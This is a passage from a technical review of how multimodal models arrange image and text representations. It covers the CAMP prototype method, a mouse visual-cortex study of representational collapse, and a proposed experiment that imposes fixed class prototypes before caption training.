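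The language model therefore uses these units, and units that Qin and colleagues selected using words control what it reports about pictures. This is better evidence that words and pictures share units than a small gap or a pair of similar plots. However, strongly raising more than one or two units often produced abnormally long, broken answers, a sign that the edits had pushed the representation outside its normal range.

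### When the modalities carry different evidence

An image and its caption mostly describe the same thing, so it makes sense to pull their representations together. In other tasks, the modalities complement each other. For example, a model might estimate the price of a holiday flat from a written description and a table with the number of bedrooms. In *CAMP*, Lopez Pellicer, Kenny and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing the representations of the same case to coincide in such tasks would erase useful information.

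CAMP maps each modality into a common space and combines the results using weights, called gates, that sum to one. It then compares the combined vector with a bank of prototypes, several for each class, and predicts the class whose closest prototypes are most similar to it. The designer imposes rules on how the bank behaves, but the geometry isn't fixed because the prototypes are learned.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list four ways such a prototype bank can fail. First, one modality can dominate the arrangement, or the modalities can group a class differently. Second, several prototypes can merge. Third, some prototypes can go unused or respond to a mixture of classes. Fourth, unusual cases can pull a prototype away from the data. A separate part of the training loss addresses each failure.

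To reduce disagreement between modalities, CAMP compares how each modality's weight is distributed over a class's prototypes and penalises the work needed to turn one distribution into the other. If images of a class mostly match prototype 1 and texts mostly match prototype 2, the penalty is large.

Without these terms, a prototype bank averaged 0.745 across 16 datasets. Adding them one at a time raised the average to 0.754, 0.766, 0.785 and, with the penalty on disagreement, 0.814. The share of unused prototypes fell from 26.6% to 2.3%, and the measured disagreement fell from 0.40 to 0.12. Apparently, a prototype bank stays orderly across modalities only if training enforces that order.

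CAMP's penalty can be zero for a class even when the image and text disagree in every case. Suppose half the images in a class match prototype 1 and half match prototype 2, and the same is true of the texts. The penalty is then zero, even if every image that matches prototype 1 is paired with a text that matches prototype 2, and vice versa. The combined vector would lie between the two prototypes, and the one that CAMP shows as the explanation might not closely resemble either source. This freedom is intended, because it lets the modalities contribute different evidence, but it means that CAMP passes the test of sharing only at the class level.

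The gates also don't measure how much each modality affects the prediction. For one flat, CAMP gave the table a weight of 61% and the text 39%. If the table's vector were equally similar to every class's prototypes, the table could have that weight without affecting which class was chosen. Removing a modality is a better test of its effect. With one modality missing, the fully trained version of CAMP averaged 0.724, compared with 0.692 for AutoGluon, a tool that builds and combines models automatically.

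### The experiment nobody has run here

None of these studies fixes class prototypes, then adds a second modality and tracks the geometry throughout. Two come close, but they preserve a geometry that earlier training produced rather than one that a designer chose. In *Pi-CCA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) summarise how a pretrained model aligns images with text and use the summary to preserve that alignment during later updates. *Preserving Cross-Modal Consistency for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains each modality while the other stays frozen as an anchor.

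The closest measurements of collapse across two such phases come from neuroscience. Wang, de Laittre and colleagues (2026) trained networks on recordings from the visual cortex of mice that watched a film, in *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features*. The networks for brain activity and for the film learned separately in the first phase, and contrastive training aligned them in the second. Each of 400 film frames was a class. Variation within classes fell in both phases, and a linear decoder identified the frame from brain activity with 99.7% accuracy after each phase.

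Collapse can therefore appear before a second modality is added and again during joint training. But Wang and colleagues did not fix any prototypes, and tight clusters in both phases don't show whether the clusters moved in between. The "drift" in their title is a change in the mice's brain activity over 90 minutes, not in the networks during training.

They also report roughly equal angles between the clusters, as in a simplex. Yet for 96% of the brain recordings, the nearest other cluster belonged to an adjacent frame. The film's order must therefore be encoded in small departures from equal spacing. A direct test should look for these departures as well as report how close the pattern is to a simplex.

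The test could start with an image classifier that has 100 classes, each randomly assigned a fixed simplex prototype. Researchers would then add a text encoder and run several versions of continued contrastive training on captioned images of the same classes.

| Version | Image classifier at the start | Image encoder during caption training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed prototypes | Frozen |
| B | Fixed prototypes | Trained, with a continuing pull towards the prototypes |
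| C | Fixed prototypes | Trained, with no pull |
| D | Learned classifier | Trained, with no pull |

Version A preserves the image geometry by construction, so it tests only whether captions can learn to fit that geometry. Comparing B with C shows whether the designer has to keep enforcing the geometry, and comparing C with D shows whether imposing it at the start had a lasting effect. Running C again without captions would separate the effect of adding captions from the effect of training longer. Each version needs several random seeds and at least two temperatures, because a low temperature alone can preserve a modality gap.

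At regular checkpoints, the researchers would measure the angles between class means and the scatter within classes in every direction, separately for each modality. They would also measure the offset between the modalities and how closely matching pairs agreed after centring. To check whether the classes had stayed in place, they would compute the cosine between each class mean and its original prototype, without any rotation to improve the fit.

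A proposed test of whether the model still uses the imposed geometry would take two images of different classes and swap only the parts of their representations that lie in the space spanned by the prototypes. If the captions the model retrieves also swap, it still uses the geometry, but if they follow the unswapped parts, it no longer does. Swapping the whole representations would give the full effect for comparison.

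These measurements would show whether the geometry survives, but not whether it helps anyone read the model. To test that, the researchers could use the original prototype directions, unchanged, to classify new images after caption training, and compare the result with a linear probe fit to version D using only a few labelled images per class. If the probe does as well, knowing the directions in advance has saved the inspector only those few labels. Repeating the comparison with a direction reserved for "outdoors" would be a harder and more informative test of the imposed geometry, because many captions omit that property, so training on them would do little to keep the direction in place.
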